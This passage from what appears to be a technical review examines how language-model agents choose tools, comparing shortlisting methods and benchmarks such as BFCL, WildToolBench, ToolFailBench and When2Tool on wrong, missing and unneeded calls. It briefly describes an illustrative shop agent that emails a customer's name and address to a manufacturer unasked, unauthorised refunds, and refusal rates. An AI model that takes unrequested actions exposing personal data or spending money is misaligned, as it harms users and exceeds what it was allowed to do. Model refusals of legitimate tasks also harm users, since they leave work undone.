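|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

A 99% success rate can make a search that shows 20 of the 58 tools look better than it is, because picking 20 tools at random would already achieve 83%. The model also still has to choose among the 20 tools, most of which are unsuitable.

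The paper tested the harm using documents. Two search methods were run on a collection of newsgroup posts, and every list of 100 results included at least one post on the right topic, but random selection would do so about 99% of the time. When a language model used the results to answer multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 66% with ten posts to 50% with 100 for one method, and from 68% to 58% for the other. Each figure comes from only 50 questions.

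When the score is zero, the agent may still succeed if its model is good enough to choose the right tool without help from the shortlist. Shortening the list also creates a risk that the search will drop the right tool. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured both effects with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 120 requests and a library of 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard.

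| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Right choice when it was on the list | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

In the middle row, a small trained program decided how many tools to show for each request. Claude chose more accurately from these shorter lists, but the comparison makes them look better than they were. The program often stopped before reaching tools that the search had ranked lower, so the calculation left out more of the difficult requests. Overall, always showing five tools scored 1.6 points higher, or about two requests in 120. The experiment also forced Claude to choose a tool every time, so it can't show whether longer lists lead to unneeded calls.

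If the search is good enough, a shortlist can rarely leave out the right tool. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 97.1% when showing three of 121 tools. If one tool suits each request, a random list of three would contain it about 2.5% of the time. But the embedding shortlists in *Graph-of-Skills* lowered scores on SkillsBench, so a good result on one library may not carry over to another.

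In *RAG-MCP*, Gan and Sun (2025) proposed searching an index of MCP servers before the model sees any tools. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), the RAG-MCP system finds the server that best matches the request and shows the model all of that server's tools. The tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery reports that this raised accuracy from 13.62% with the full catalogue to 43.13% and cut prompt length by over half. Writers often quote these figures in favour of shortlisting.

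Even with the search, the model was wrong more than half the time. Song and Wei cite the lower figure, 13.62%, as the accuracy with 11,100 tools, but that is hard to reconcile with the reported saving in prompt length. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues put a tool description at roughly 200 tokens, so 11,100 of them would fill more than two million tokens. Including only a single server's tools would shorten that prompt by about 99%, far more than the "over half" reported. The 13.62% probably comes from a much smaller catalogue, so it is poor evidence about libraries of thousands of tools.

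### Whether stronger models cope better

More capable models did better in several of these comparisons. With 202 skills, Sonnet used only helpful ones in 81% of runs, while Haiku did so in 29%. GPT-4o handled similar competitors much better than GPT-4o mini did. The Claude models in these studies are no longer Anthropic's newest, so adding skills may well hurt current agents less than the figures above suggest.

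Stronger models did not always do better, though. Sonnet invoked distractors about three times as often as Haiku, apparently because it used skills more readily in general. GPT-4o's accuracy halved at a slightly smaller library size than GPT-4o mini's, though Li notes that the difference may be an artifact of the fit. Opus 4.6, the most capable Claude model tested, still overlooked useful skills in a library of five. These comparisons also involve few models, and only Song and Wei, and Li, compared models of different strength from the same company under the same conditions.

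How much further the loss can shrink depends on why the skills are hard to tell apart. A better model should make fewer mistakes when the descriptions differ in a way that matters for the request, as those of `calculate_sum` and `compute_average` do. But if two skills have the same description, as a project's two `deploy` skills might, no model can tell them apart by reading it.

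## Benchmarks of choosing the wrong tool

To count wrong choices, researchers first have to decide what the right choice was. Some of the choices counted as wrong in the skill-library experiments by Song and Wei and by Li may have been reasonable. Public benchmarks of tool use have the same problem, and their scores depend on how their designers handle it.

### Three ways to mark a call

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's agent, "Order 1182 arrived broken. Please refund it." The benchmark's answer key contains a single call, `issue_refund(order = 1182)`. One agent looks up the order to confirm that it arrived before refunding it, which is acceptable. Another refunds the order but then causes a privacy problem by emailing the manufacturer an unrequested complaint containing the customer's name and address.

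| Marking method | Agent that looks up the order first | Agent that also sends the email |
|---|---|---|
| The calls must match the key exactly | Wrong | Wrong |
| The calls in the key must be present | Right | Right |
| The order database must end in the expected state | Right | Right |
| A language model judges the run | Depends on its instructions | Depends on its instructions |

The first two methods compare the agent's calls with a reference call. An exact match catches the email but also fails the careful agent, while the looser match passes both. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), for instance, counts a task as correct if every required call is present with the right arguments, a rule that, taken literally, ignores any extra calls.

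Checking the final state allows an agent to reach the same result in different ways. But the check covers only what the benchmark's designers chose to compare, so comparing a database of orders would miss an email the agent sent. It can also fail an agent for a harmless difference, such as adding the note "arrived broken" to the order, because the database would no longer match the expected state.

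A model acting as judge could mark the lookup correct and the email wrong, as a person probably would. However, judges cost more to run, their verdicts vary, and their instructions can be as strict as an exact match. The judge prompt in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses the rules of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, under which `Get_Weather` is wrong if the answer key has `get_weather`.

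These problems affect published scores. *Forethought* (2026), which evaluates a method for making a model's reasoning checkable, reports that the Berkeley leaderboard's scoring of longer conversations failed some correct runs. Three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing failures. They reclassified a run as correct if it reached the same state as the reference by another valid route, differed only in formatting, or did setup that the reference left out. They kept the failure if the agent had taken an unrequested action with real side effects, even when the user would have seen a similar result. The paper doesn't give the number of corrections for each system, and nobody independent has checked the corrections, so the review shows that such scoring mistakes occur but not how often.

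Answer keys and checking programs can also be wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system that sends each request to one of several models, reports incorrect functions and arguments in the key of ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational tasks. It also reports that the Berkeley checker crashed on certain nested arguments (arguments that contain further named values). When the checker crashed, it marked the whole task wrong, whatever the model had written.

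### The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard

Several of the experiments described earlier used tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe it as the standard way to evaluate function calls. Its tasks fall into these main types:

| Task type | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Simple | Filling in a call to the one function offered |
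| Multiple | Choosing among several functions |
| Parallel | Making two or more independent calls for one request |
| Parallel multiple | Choosing among several functions and making several calls |
| Irrelevance | Declining when no function fits |
| Multi-turn | Working through a conversation, sometimes with a function or a piece of information missing, or with a very long context |

According to the project's package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the benchmark's first version had the simple, multiple and parallel tasks. Version 2 added "live" tasks, which companies and open-source developers contributed. Version 3 added the multi-turn tasks, and version 4, the current one, adds web search and memory.

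For single-turn tasks, BFCL's checker breaks each call into its function name and arguments (an abstract syntax tree) and compares these with the reference, so differences in spacing, for example, don't matter. *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it tested because its matching is deterministic and needs no judge. In multi-turn tasks, calls change the state of simulated systems, and the scoring takes that state into account.

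A model's overall BFCL score is a weak measure of how well it selects tools. The simple tasks provide only one function, so the model can't pick the wrong one. In the others, a model fails whether it picks the wrong function or picks the right one and gets an argument wrong. Version 4 also counts memory and web search toward the overall score. The "multiple" tasks come closest to testing selection, but a model can fail those because of its arguments too.

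*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* scored selection separately in September 2026. It used 300 Berkeley tasks and varied the number of functions on offer from 2 to 64. Accuracy was 98.4% across the resulting 1,800 choices, and only 0.3 percentage points lower with 64 functions than with 2. None of the 29 errors involved choosing an added function.

This result looks very different from the losses that Song and Wei and Li measured with larger libraries, but the added functions were deliberately about distant topics. It therefore supports the view that similarity among tools causes more trouble than their number. On a separate set of 100 cases that tested whether a function applied at all, accuracy was only 52%.

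Choosing between clearly different functions in response to one complete request seems nearly solved for current systems. Even the small open models in Chen's attention study usually named the right tool when they wrote freely. In 2025, Patil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single-turn calls and listed memory, dynamic decision-making and long tasks as the open problems.

Differences of a few points between published BFCL scores may come from the set-up rather than the model. Some models can call functions either in a built-in format or as ordinary text, and the software that reads the call differs between models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tests both formats where possible and reports the better score. Other papers use only part of the benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* uses 309 single-turn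 tasks, while *Notation Matters* leaves out the live tasks and uses about 2,040 others.

### MetaTool

MetaTool, which Huang, Shi and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to separate two decisions: whether to use a tool, and which one. The first part has 1,040 requests, according to *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025). For the second, Lee and colleagues list 4,287 test cases with 199 tools, in four groups:

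- Similar tools, such as one for Sudoku and one for tic-tac-toe.
- Tools suited to a particular kind of user, such as a student or a software engineer.
- Requests for which the list contains no suitable tool.
- Requests that need more than one tool.

Each group isolates one difficulty, so a low score points to a particular weakness in a way that an overall BFCL score doesn't. Using these groups, Lee and colleagues found that renaming tools helped GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, choose several tools but hardly helped it tell similar ones apart.

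In MetaTool, the model only names a tool. It doesn't run the tool, read a result or respond to a second message from the user.

### WildToolBench

In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a large collection of user logs and found three habits that earlier benchmarks mostly ignored. Users combine several simple requests in one message. They leave out information they gave earlier, for example by asking about the weather in Beijing and then "How about Shanghai?" They also switch between giving tasks, asking about the results and chatting.

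The WildToolBench benchmark contains 256 conversations with four tasks each, or 1,024 tasks in all. Language models drafted the tasks, using real messages from the logs as examples, and human experts chose the best drafts and rewrote them to sound less tidy. A quarter of the tasks need one tool call, and a quarter need several. In another quarter the agent should ask for missing information, and in the rest it should answer in words.

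The scoring addresses one weakness of reference matching by accepting any valid order of calls. Annotators marked which calls depend on which others, and a program listed every permissible order. Suppose an agent must search for films and then look up the results, and must also create an empty slide. It can create the slide before, between or after the other two calls, or at the same time as either of them, and all five options count as correct. The agent still fails if it makes a sensible call that isn't in the answer key, such as an extra lookup.

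Yu and colleagues tested 57 models, none newer than 2025, and the best completed all four tasks in only 14.5% of conversations. This figure, which they emphasise, sounds worse than it is. The same model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed 61% of individual tasks. It succeeded at 78%, 64%, 52% and 50% of the first, second, third and fourth tasks, and if those successes were independent, it would complete all four in

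$$0.78\times0.64\times0.52\times0.50\approx0.13$$

or 13% of conversations. The low score for whole conversations is therefore mostly what four moderately hard tasks in a row would produce. The decline from the first task to the fourth is more informative, because later tasks rely more on what came before. Accuracy also fell when the type of task changed more often within a conversation. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to models repeating their own earlier behaviour, so that a model that has just called a tool tends to call one again.

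Yu and colleagues' analysis of the errors contrasts Gemini 2.0 Thinking, from December 2024, with Grok-4, from July 2025. Their table also includes GPT-5, from August 2025. They don't state what the percentages are shares of, but each model's percentages add up to 100% and convert to whole numbers of failed tasks.

| Error category | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Grok-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 24.56% (98 tasks) | 3.72% (19) | 15.93% (83) |
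| Wrong name or missing information | 8.02% (32) | 24.07% (123) | 13.05% (68) |
| Redundant call | 23.06% (92) | 17.81% (91) | 31.67% (165) |
| "Wrong refusal" | 3.26% (13) | 17.03% (87) | 6.91% (36) |
| Call error | 18.05% (72) | 10.18% (52) | 10.17% (53) |
| Early termination | 4.76% (19) | 5.68% (29) | 3.65% (19) |
| Errors in arguments | 18.29% (73) | 21.53% (110) | 18.62% (97) |
| All failed tasks | 399 | 511 | 521 |

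Grok-4's 24.07% is therefore a share of its failures. Across all 1,024 tasks, Grok-4 made this error in 12.0% and Gemini in 3.1%. Gemini refused in 9.6% of all tasks and Grok-4 in 1.9%. These figures also fit Yu and colleagues' description of Gemini as cautious and Grok-4 as eager.

Grok-4 may not have chosen the wrong tool that often. The category's full name, "Wrong Name / Missing Info", suggests that it also includes calls made without required information. Grok-4 was weak at asking for missing information, succeeding in 34% of the tasks that required it, compared with Gemini's 52%. Some of the 123 errors may therefore be calls to the right tool made too soon.

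"Wrong refusal" is also a confusing name, because the category apparently covers unneeded calls, where the model called a tool when it should have answered in words. For both Gemini and Grok-4, the number of wrong refusals equals the number of conversational tasks the model failed, 13 and 87 respectively.

Calling tools less readily helped Gemini on this benchmark because half the tasks required a question or a plain answer instead, and Gemini did far better on those. On the half that needed tools, Grok-4 averaged slightly higher, at 50% to Gemini's 48%. An agent that mostly handles tasks that clearly need tools might do just as well with Grok-4, which calls them more readily, if a wrong call does little harm.

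GPT-5's 165 redundant calls are also hard to interpret, because the category doesn't separate lookups from calls that changed something. A user might not mind extra lookups to check something before acting, like the first shop agent's, but redundant calls that changed something could be the most serious errors in the table.

Some of the low scores probably come from the software around the models. Llama 3.3 70B completed 3.5% of the single-call tasks, while Qwen3 0.6B, which is more than a hundred times smaller, completed 46%. Llama seems more likely to have failed because of a mismatch in how its calls were written or read than because it lacked the ability. Yu and colleagues also limited output to 512 tokens for the open models they ran themselves, a limit that could cut off a reasoning model before it reached its call.

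### International Tool Calling

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, distinguish between tools that a model invents, leaves out and adds. Their dataset has 17,540 tasks, 1,750 of them kept for testing, and uses 3,571 real web services from 40 countries. The tasks are in 29 languages, with about 70% in English. The dataset includes groups of services with similar names or outputs to test whether a model picks the right one.

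They score selection by comparing the tools the model named with those in the key:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct tools named}}{\text{all tools named}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct tools named}}{\text{tools in the key}}$$

If a customer wants a refund and a replacement, the answer key lists `issue_refund` and `create_order`. An agent that only issues the refund has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½. If it issues the refund but emails the manufacturer instead of placing the order, precision and recall are both ½. The F1 score combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high.

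Zhang and Zhu tested 24 models from 2024 and early 2025. In every one, missing tools were the largest category of selection error.

| Model | Released | F1 for selection | Invented tools | Missing tools | Extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 89.0% | 47.2% | 49.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 83.9% | 0% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 83.3% | 0.4% | 80.2% | 19.4% |
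| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 81.2% | 22.1% | 68.8% | 9.1% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 60.9% | 34.8% | 62.3% | 2.9% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's selection errors. Invented tools account for 47.2% of GPT-4o's errors but a smaller share of its tasks, because it made relatively few errors.

The dataset has no category for calling a real tool in place of the right one. When a model does this, the call to the right tool is missing, so some of the "missing" errors may be wrong selections. These errors therefore don't establish that models mostly fail by calling too few tools, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did fail that way with a large skill library.

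Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores suggest that it picked wrong tools as well as leaving tools out. If it had only left tools out, the formulas would give it a much higher precision than recall, but the two were almost equal, at 84.6% and 83.5%. It never invented a tool, so the incorrect tools it named must have been real ones. However, some of the reported F1 scores don't follow from the reported precision and recall. For example, GPT-4o's should be 89.2%, but the paper gives 89.0%. Zhang and Zhu may have averaged the scores task by task, in which case a task with no call could lower precision as well as recall. The published figures therefore don't show whether leaving tools out or picking wrong ones was the more common error.

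The answer key may also favour some models. GPT-4o wrote the requests, and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the candidate answers. The models ranked each other's answers, and human experts made the final choice. Zhang and Zhu used three models to reduce bias towards any one of them, but GPT-4o, which also wrote the requests, got the highest score.

Training on the dataset raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score for tool selection from 53% to 98%, well above GPT-4o's. A small model is unlikely to have become better than GPT-4o at choosing tools in general, so part of the gain probably comes from learning the dataset's conventions. Some of the gain carried over to Seal-Tools, where the trained model's precision rose by 24 points to 90%.

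### Comparing the error categories

WildToolBench and the International Tool Calling dataset divide up errors differently, and neither isolates wrong selection.

| | WildToolBench | International Tool Calling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong selection | Shares a category with missing information | No category of its own |
| Invented tool | No category of its own | "Hallucinating" a tool |
| Missed call | "Refusal", and probably "early termination" | "Missing" tool |
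| Unneeded call | "Redundant call" and "wrong refusal" | "Extra" tool |
| Wrong arguments | Included in the same 100% | Counted separately |
| What 100% stands for | The model's failed tasks | The model's selection errors |
| Newest models tested | August 2025 | Early 2025 |

Grok-4's 24% for wrong names can't be compared with GPT-4o's 47% for invented tools, because the percentages cover different categories and are calculated from different totals. The same is true of Gemini 2.0 Thinking's 25% for refusals and Gemini 2.0 Pro's 86% for missing tools.

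Every model in WildToolBench attempted the same 1,024 tasks, so the models' error shares can be compared once they are converted to numbers of tasks. In the International Tool Calling results, selection scores can be compared across models, but error shares only describe the mix of errors within one model. BFCL and MetaTool mostly classify tasks rather than errors, so their results can be compared when the task type, version and set-up are the same. Lee and colleagues' classification separates invented tool names from wrong selections of real tools, but it covers only small models.

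Neither WildToolBench nor the International Tool Calling dataset has published results for a model released in 2026. The 98.4% result from September 2026 is more recent, but it was measured on much easier choices. The newer papers that use the Berkeley tasks mostly compare data formats or agent designs, and don't break down wrong selections by type.

### Whether a benchmark records the consequences

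MetaTool, WildToolBench and the International Tool Calling dataset score a model's tool calls without measuring what the calls changed. A wrong weather lookup and a wrong refund therefore each count as one failed task.

In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, a wrong call can change the simulated system, and the scoring can detect the change. ToolSandbox, another benchmark with simulated tools, also checks milestones along the way, so it can show whether an agent recovered from an error. *Prefix Executability* (2026) replays 4,800 runs on the two benchmarks call by call and records the first call that failed, the type of error and whether the agent still completed the task.

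Such a record would show when an agent fails several times before succeeding, which a score based only on the outcome would not. But it covers only calls that can't be executed, so it would miss the many harmful calls that can, such as a refund for the wrong order. To catch those, a benchmark has to compare the changes the agent made with the changes the user asked for, as *Forethought*'s annotators did by hand. Even then, a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a £5 refund to the wrong customer from a £5,000 one.

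## Benchmarks of calling a tool when none is needed

If every task in a benchmark needs a tool, a model that calls one in reply to every message loses no marks. Chen's attention study and Faghih and colleagues' experiment with edited descriptions both had this limit. A benchmark in which no task needs a tool has the opposite fault, because a model that never calls one gets full marks.

A test of unneeded calls has to include both tasks that need a tool and tasks that don't, and score the two groups separately. Suppose 75 tasks need a tool and 25 don't. A model that always calls a tool, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 75% overall despite getting all 25 of the other tasks wrong.

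### The Berkeley irrelevance test

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard includes irrelevance tasks, in which none of the available functions fits the request, so the model should reply in words. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 240 such tasks in the original set and 884 in the live set. Only 16 live tasks check that the model calls a function when one is relevant.

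*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three fine-tuned models, which called a function when none was needed 17, 11 and 6 times in 240 tasks. The function on offer overlapped with the request in its name or parameters. For example, a model tested in the paper responded to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas." by calling `lawsuit_search`.

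*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the same pattern. In the failures the researchers sampled, the model called the function closest in topic and made up the arguments the user hadn't supplied. They blame their own training data, in which a request on a tool's topic always led to a call. When they added near misses (requests on the right topic that the tool can't handle), the model's accuracy on irrelevance tasks rose from 75.0% to 89.6%, close to its level before any of this training. However, the model became worse at asking for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools.

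Recent scores vary widely:

| Model | Correctly made no call | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.5% | Irrelevance | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | Irrelevance | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 76.0% | Average of original and live | *TOUMAII* |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 69.6% and 66.4% | Original and live | *Apertus 1.5* |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | Irrelevance | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |

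These are small open models, and three teams ran them with different software, so the table is a poor guide to the strongest current systems. It does show how much training matters. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its predecessor's scores. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports that training Granite on one set of tool-calling examples slightly improved its accuracy on the live tasks but cut its irrelevance score to between 66% and 69%.

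*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also shows why irrelevance tasks need their own score. Mistral and Llama did almost equally well at writing correct calls (54.5% and 55.5%), but Mistral made a call in over half of the irrelevance tasks and Llama in about a fifth. A fourth model's score of 97.5% for correctly making no call was false, because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its calls. The fault is easy to spot when both scores are available, since the model's accuracy on tasks that did need a call was 10.5%.

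A second model can catch some of these errors by reviewing each call before it runs. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), adding a reviewer raised an agent's irrelevance score from 84.9% to 89.6%. At first, the reviewer also rejected valid calls as incomplete because they had no results yet.

### ToolFailBench

The irrelevance test covers functions that can't help. An agent can also call a relevant, working tool when the model could have answered without it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each field has nine tools, which are available in both the 150 tasks that need one and the 50 control tasks that don't. In finance, for example, a request for a company's current price-to-earnings ratio needs a tool, while a question about how dollar-cost averaging works doesn't.

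When a task needs a tool, the tool returns an invented value that differs from the one the model probably learned in training. For example, it might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. Soni counts the tool use as clean if the model calls the expected tool and reports the returned value without adding made-up data. A fixed program and two language models each label every run, and the majority label becomes the result.

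| Model | Clean use when a tool was needed | Skipped the needed tool | Called a tool in control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84% | 17.45% | 1.20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 77.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 98.39% |

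Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean use among the 19 models, though its small lead over the next two could be due to chance. Seventeen of the 19 called a tool in fewer than 2% of the control tasks, and twelve of those never did. They more often failed by skipping a tool they needed. Some of those skips are probably wrong selections, because both judging models were told to record a skip whenever the expected tool was missing, even if the tested model had called another one.

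The two Llama 3.1 models called tools almost regardless of the question. Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as the bigger Llama model but made no unneeded calls, so size doesn't explain the difference. Soni attributes this to the model family and its training.

The low rates in the rest of the table may make those models look better than they would without explicit instructions. Soni's finance prompt includes a section on when not to call a tool, with instructions to answer conceptual questions directly and a list of typical wordings such as "what is X". Llama 3.1 made unneeded calls despite this rule. An agent with only tool descriptions would have to work the rule out for itself, and might do worse than the models that followed it.

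Llama 3.1 8B refrained from calling a tool in 79% of the Berkeley irrelevance tasks, but in under 2% of Soni's control tasks. The prompts and software differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can recognise when a tool is unsuitable and still fail to recognise when a suitable tool isn't needed.

### When2Tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, varied the need for a tool by degrees. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments, each with its own tools, and 2,700 test tasks at three levels of difficulty. It covers three reasons for needing a tool:

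| What the model has to judge | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it can do the calculation | 20 + 20 | Arithmetic with numbers in the trillions |
| Whether it knows the fact | The capital of France | The date of an invented event |
| Whether it can follow all the steps | The output of `print(2+3)` | The output of a program with 20 rounds of calculation |

The six models tested, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, called tools far more often than necessary. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls, or about two per task. Telling models to use tools only if necessary had little effect, and stronger wording reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. The table shows the average effect of these instructions across all six models, compared with a neutral prompt.

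| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 points |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 points |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −28.7 points |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 points |

Prompting the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool didn't solve the problem either. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

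The last row is the researchers' own method. It relies on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state (the numbers the model has computed internally after reading the prompt). To train the probe, Sun and colleagues made each model attempt 900 tasks without tools. If the model failed a task, they labelled the tool as necessary. The probe then learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn a hidden state $h$ into an estimated probability that the model needs the tool:

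$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

On new tasks, the probe usually ranked those that needed a tool above those that didn't. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. Random guessing would give 0.5.

Probe&Prefill uses the estimate in three steps:

1. The model reads the request and the tool definitions, as it would anyway, and the harness takes the hidden state at the last token.
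2. The probe calculates $p$, and the harness compares it with a threshold $\tau$ set by the developer.
3. The harness writes the first sentence of the model's reply. If $p$ is below $\tau$, the sentence is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it is "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite.

Suppose the probe gives 235 × 48 a $p$ of 0.2 and the product of two numbers in the trillions a $p$ of 0.9. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the harness steers the model away from the calculator for the first and towards it for the second. Raising $\tau$ removes more calls, though the paper's text mistakenly states the opposite.

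With $\tau$ at 0.5, the method removed 38% of all calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Most of the removed calls were on easy tasks, which didn't need the tool. The method removed 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard one. On Search-o1, a test of agents that search for information, it cut search calls by up to 56% without lowering accuracy. Unlike SelSkill, it doesn't retrain the model, but the developer needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most closed models. The opening sentence was also only partly effective on the Llama models, so the harness had to force the choice by starting the reply in the format of a direct answer or a tool call.

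Sun and colleagues conclude that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. Chen used attention weights to reach a similar conclusion about wrong selections. A successful probe shows that the information is in the hidden state, but the model may not be using it to judge whether it needs a tool. Many of these tasks are also visibly hard, for example because they contain very long numbers, and a probe could learn to detect that. The probe did work in environments it hadn't been trained on, but only if they were in the same one of the three categories as its training environments.

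### Need, belief and benefit

When2Tool counts a tool as necessary if the model fails without it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates that need from whether the model believes it needs help and whether the call improves the answer. The researchers ran each task without the tool, with a required call, and with the choice left to the model. They also asked the model whether it needed help, without describing the tool.

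Let $s_{\text{without}}$ and $s_{\text{with}}$ be the scores, from 0 to 1, for the first two runs. The model needs the tool if $s_{\text{without}}$ is below an acceptable level. The benefit of the call is

$$\Delta=s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{without}}\le 1-s_{\text{without}}$$

The limit on the right holds because no score exceeds 1. A call can't improve an answer that would already be perfect, and may make it worse. When the researchers asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue", it described the colour and got a factuality score of 1. With web search, it described Coventry City football club, whose nickname is the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58.

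Across 500 such questions, search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's weak or middling answers and worsened 32% of its good ones. Part of that contrast is unavoidable because good answers have little room to improve. *ToolGate* (2026) found a similar balance in agents that answer questions about images. Of their tool calls, 11.8% corrected the agent's answer, 9.9% made a correct answer wrong, and the rest had no immediate effect.

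Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, on three tasks with web search and three with a calculator:

| Task | Score without the tool | Score with compulsory calls | Score when GPT-5.5 chose | How often it chose to call | How often a call helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing people, places and things (search) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 39% |
| Real users' questions (search) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 32% | 40% |
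| Short factual questions (search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 49% | 11% |
| Word problems with large numbers (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 29% | 4% |
| Products of two to seven numbers (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% | 1% |
| Squares of numbers with up to 40 digits (calculator) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 19% |

The paper gives 100% as the last figure, but GPT-5.5 got 81% of those squares right unaided, so only the other 19% could improve.

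GPT-5.5 used the calculator for two-thirds of the products, although it would have got 99% of them right without it. Those calls can still be reasonable, because "helped" is judged in hindsight and the model doesn't know beforehand which product it will get wrong. If a calculator has no drawbacks and prevents one error in a hundred, it is sensible to use it every time. The third row is a better example of poor judgement, because GPT-5.5 searched for about half of the questions and compulsory searching lowered its score by eight points.

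The hindsight standard also overstates how much better the model could have chosen in the search tasks. GPT-5.5's answers vary between attempts, so picking the better of two attempts raises the score even when the tool doesn't help.

The models' stated need for help did not reliably predict whether they called the tool. GPT-5.5 sometimes called it after answering that it needed no help, and the models' stated need changed with the wording of the question. Wu and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the open models' hidden states, as Sun and colleagues did. When the classifier decided when to search, GPT-OSS-120B's score for describing people, places and things rose from 0.72 to 0.76. The gain came from searching more often, in 72% of cases instead of 30%, so this model's main fault had been not searching when it should have.

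These classifiers were much less accurate than the When2Tool probes. On real users' questions, their AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 across the six open models, not far above chance. Wu and colleagues used only the model's last layer and had another model judge factuality, and both choices could have lowered the result. But ordinary questions also contain fewer obvious signs of difficulty than arithmetic with numbers in the trillions, so the claim that models already encode whether they need a tool is less well supported outside tests like When2Tool. Predicting whether a call would help was even harder, because that depends on what the tool returns.

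### Wasted calls and harmful calls

Many of the unneeded calls in these studies are still expected. Someone who gives an agent a calculator expects the agent to use it for multiplication, even when the problem is easy. The call to `lawsuit_search` is a clearer example of an unexpected call, as are the Llama models' calls in ToolFailBench, which the prompt had ruled out.

Almost all the calls were also searches, look-ups or calculations. An unneeded one wastes time and money and sometimes spoils an answer, but it doesn't send, delete or pay for anything. The errors in the irrelevance test could plausibly also occur with tools that do. If a customer asks how long refunds take, `issue_refund` is related to the question, and an agent that makes up missing arguments could call it with an invented order number. But a model might be less likely to make an unneeded call to a tool whose description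 mentions a payment. The four benchmarks can't show whether it is, because they don't compare harmless tools with risky ones.

The idea of need also doesn't apply well to tools that take actions. A model can multiply small numbers without a calculator, so it makes sense to ask whether it needs one. But no model can refund an order without the refund tool, so a probe that detects what the model can't do alone would indicate that the call is needed even when the customer doesn't want a refund. For such tools, the question is whether the user has authorised the action.

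A rate of unneeded calls that is acceptable for searches may be far too high for payments. If an agent handles 10,000 messages a day that don't call for a refund, and issues a refund for 1% of them, it makes 100 unwanted payments a day. A model that made no unneeded calls in Soni's 250 control tasks could still have a true rate of about 1%.

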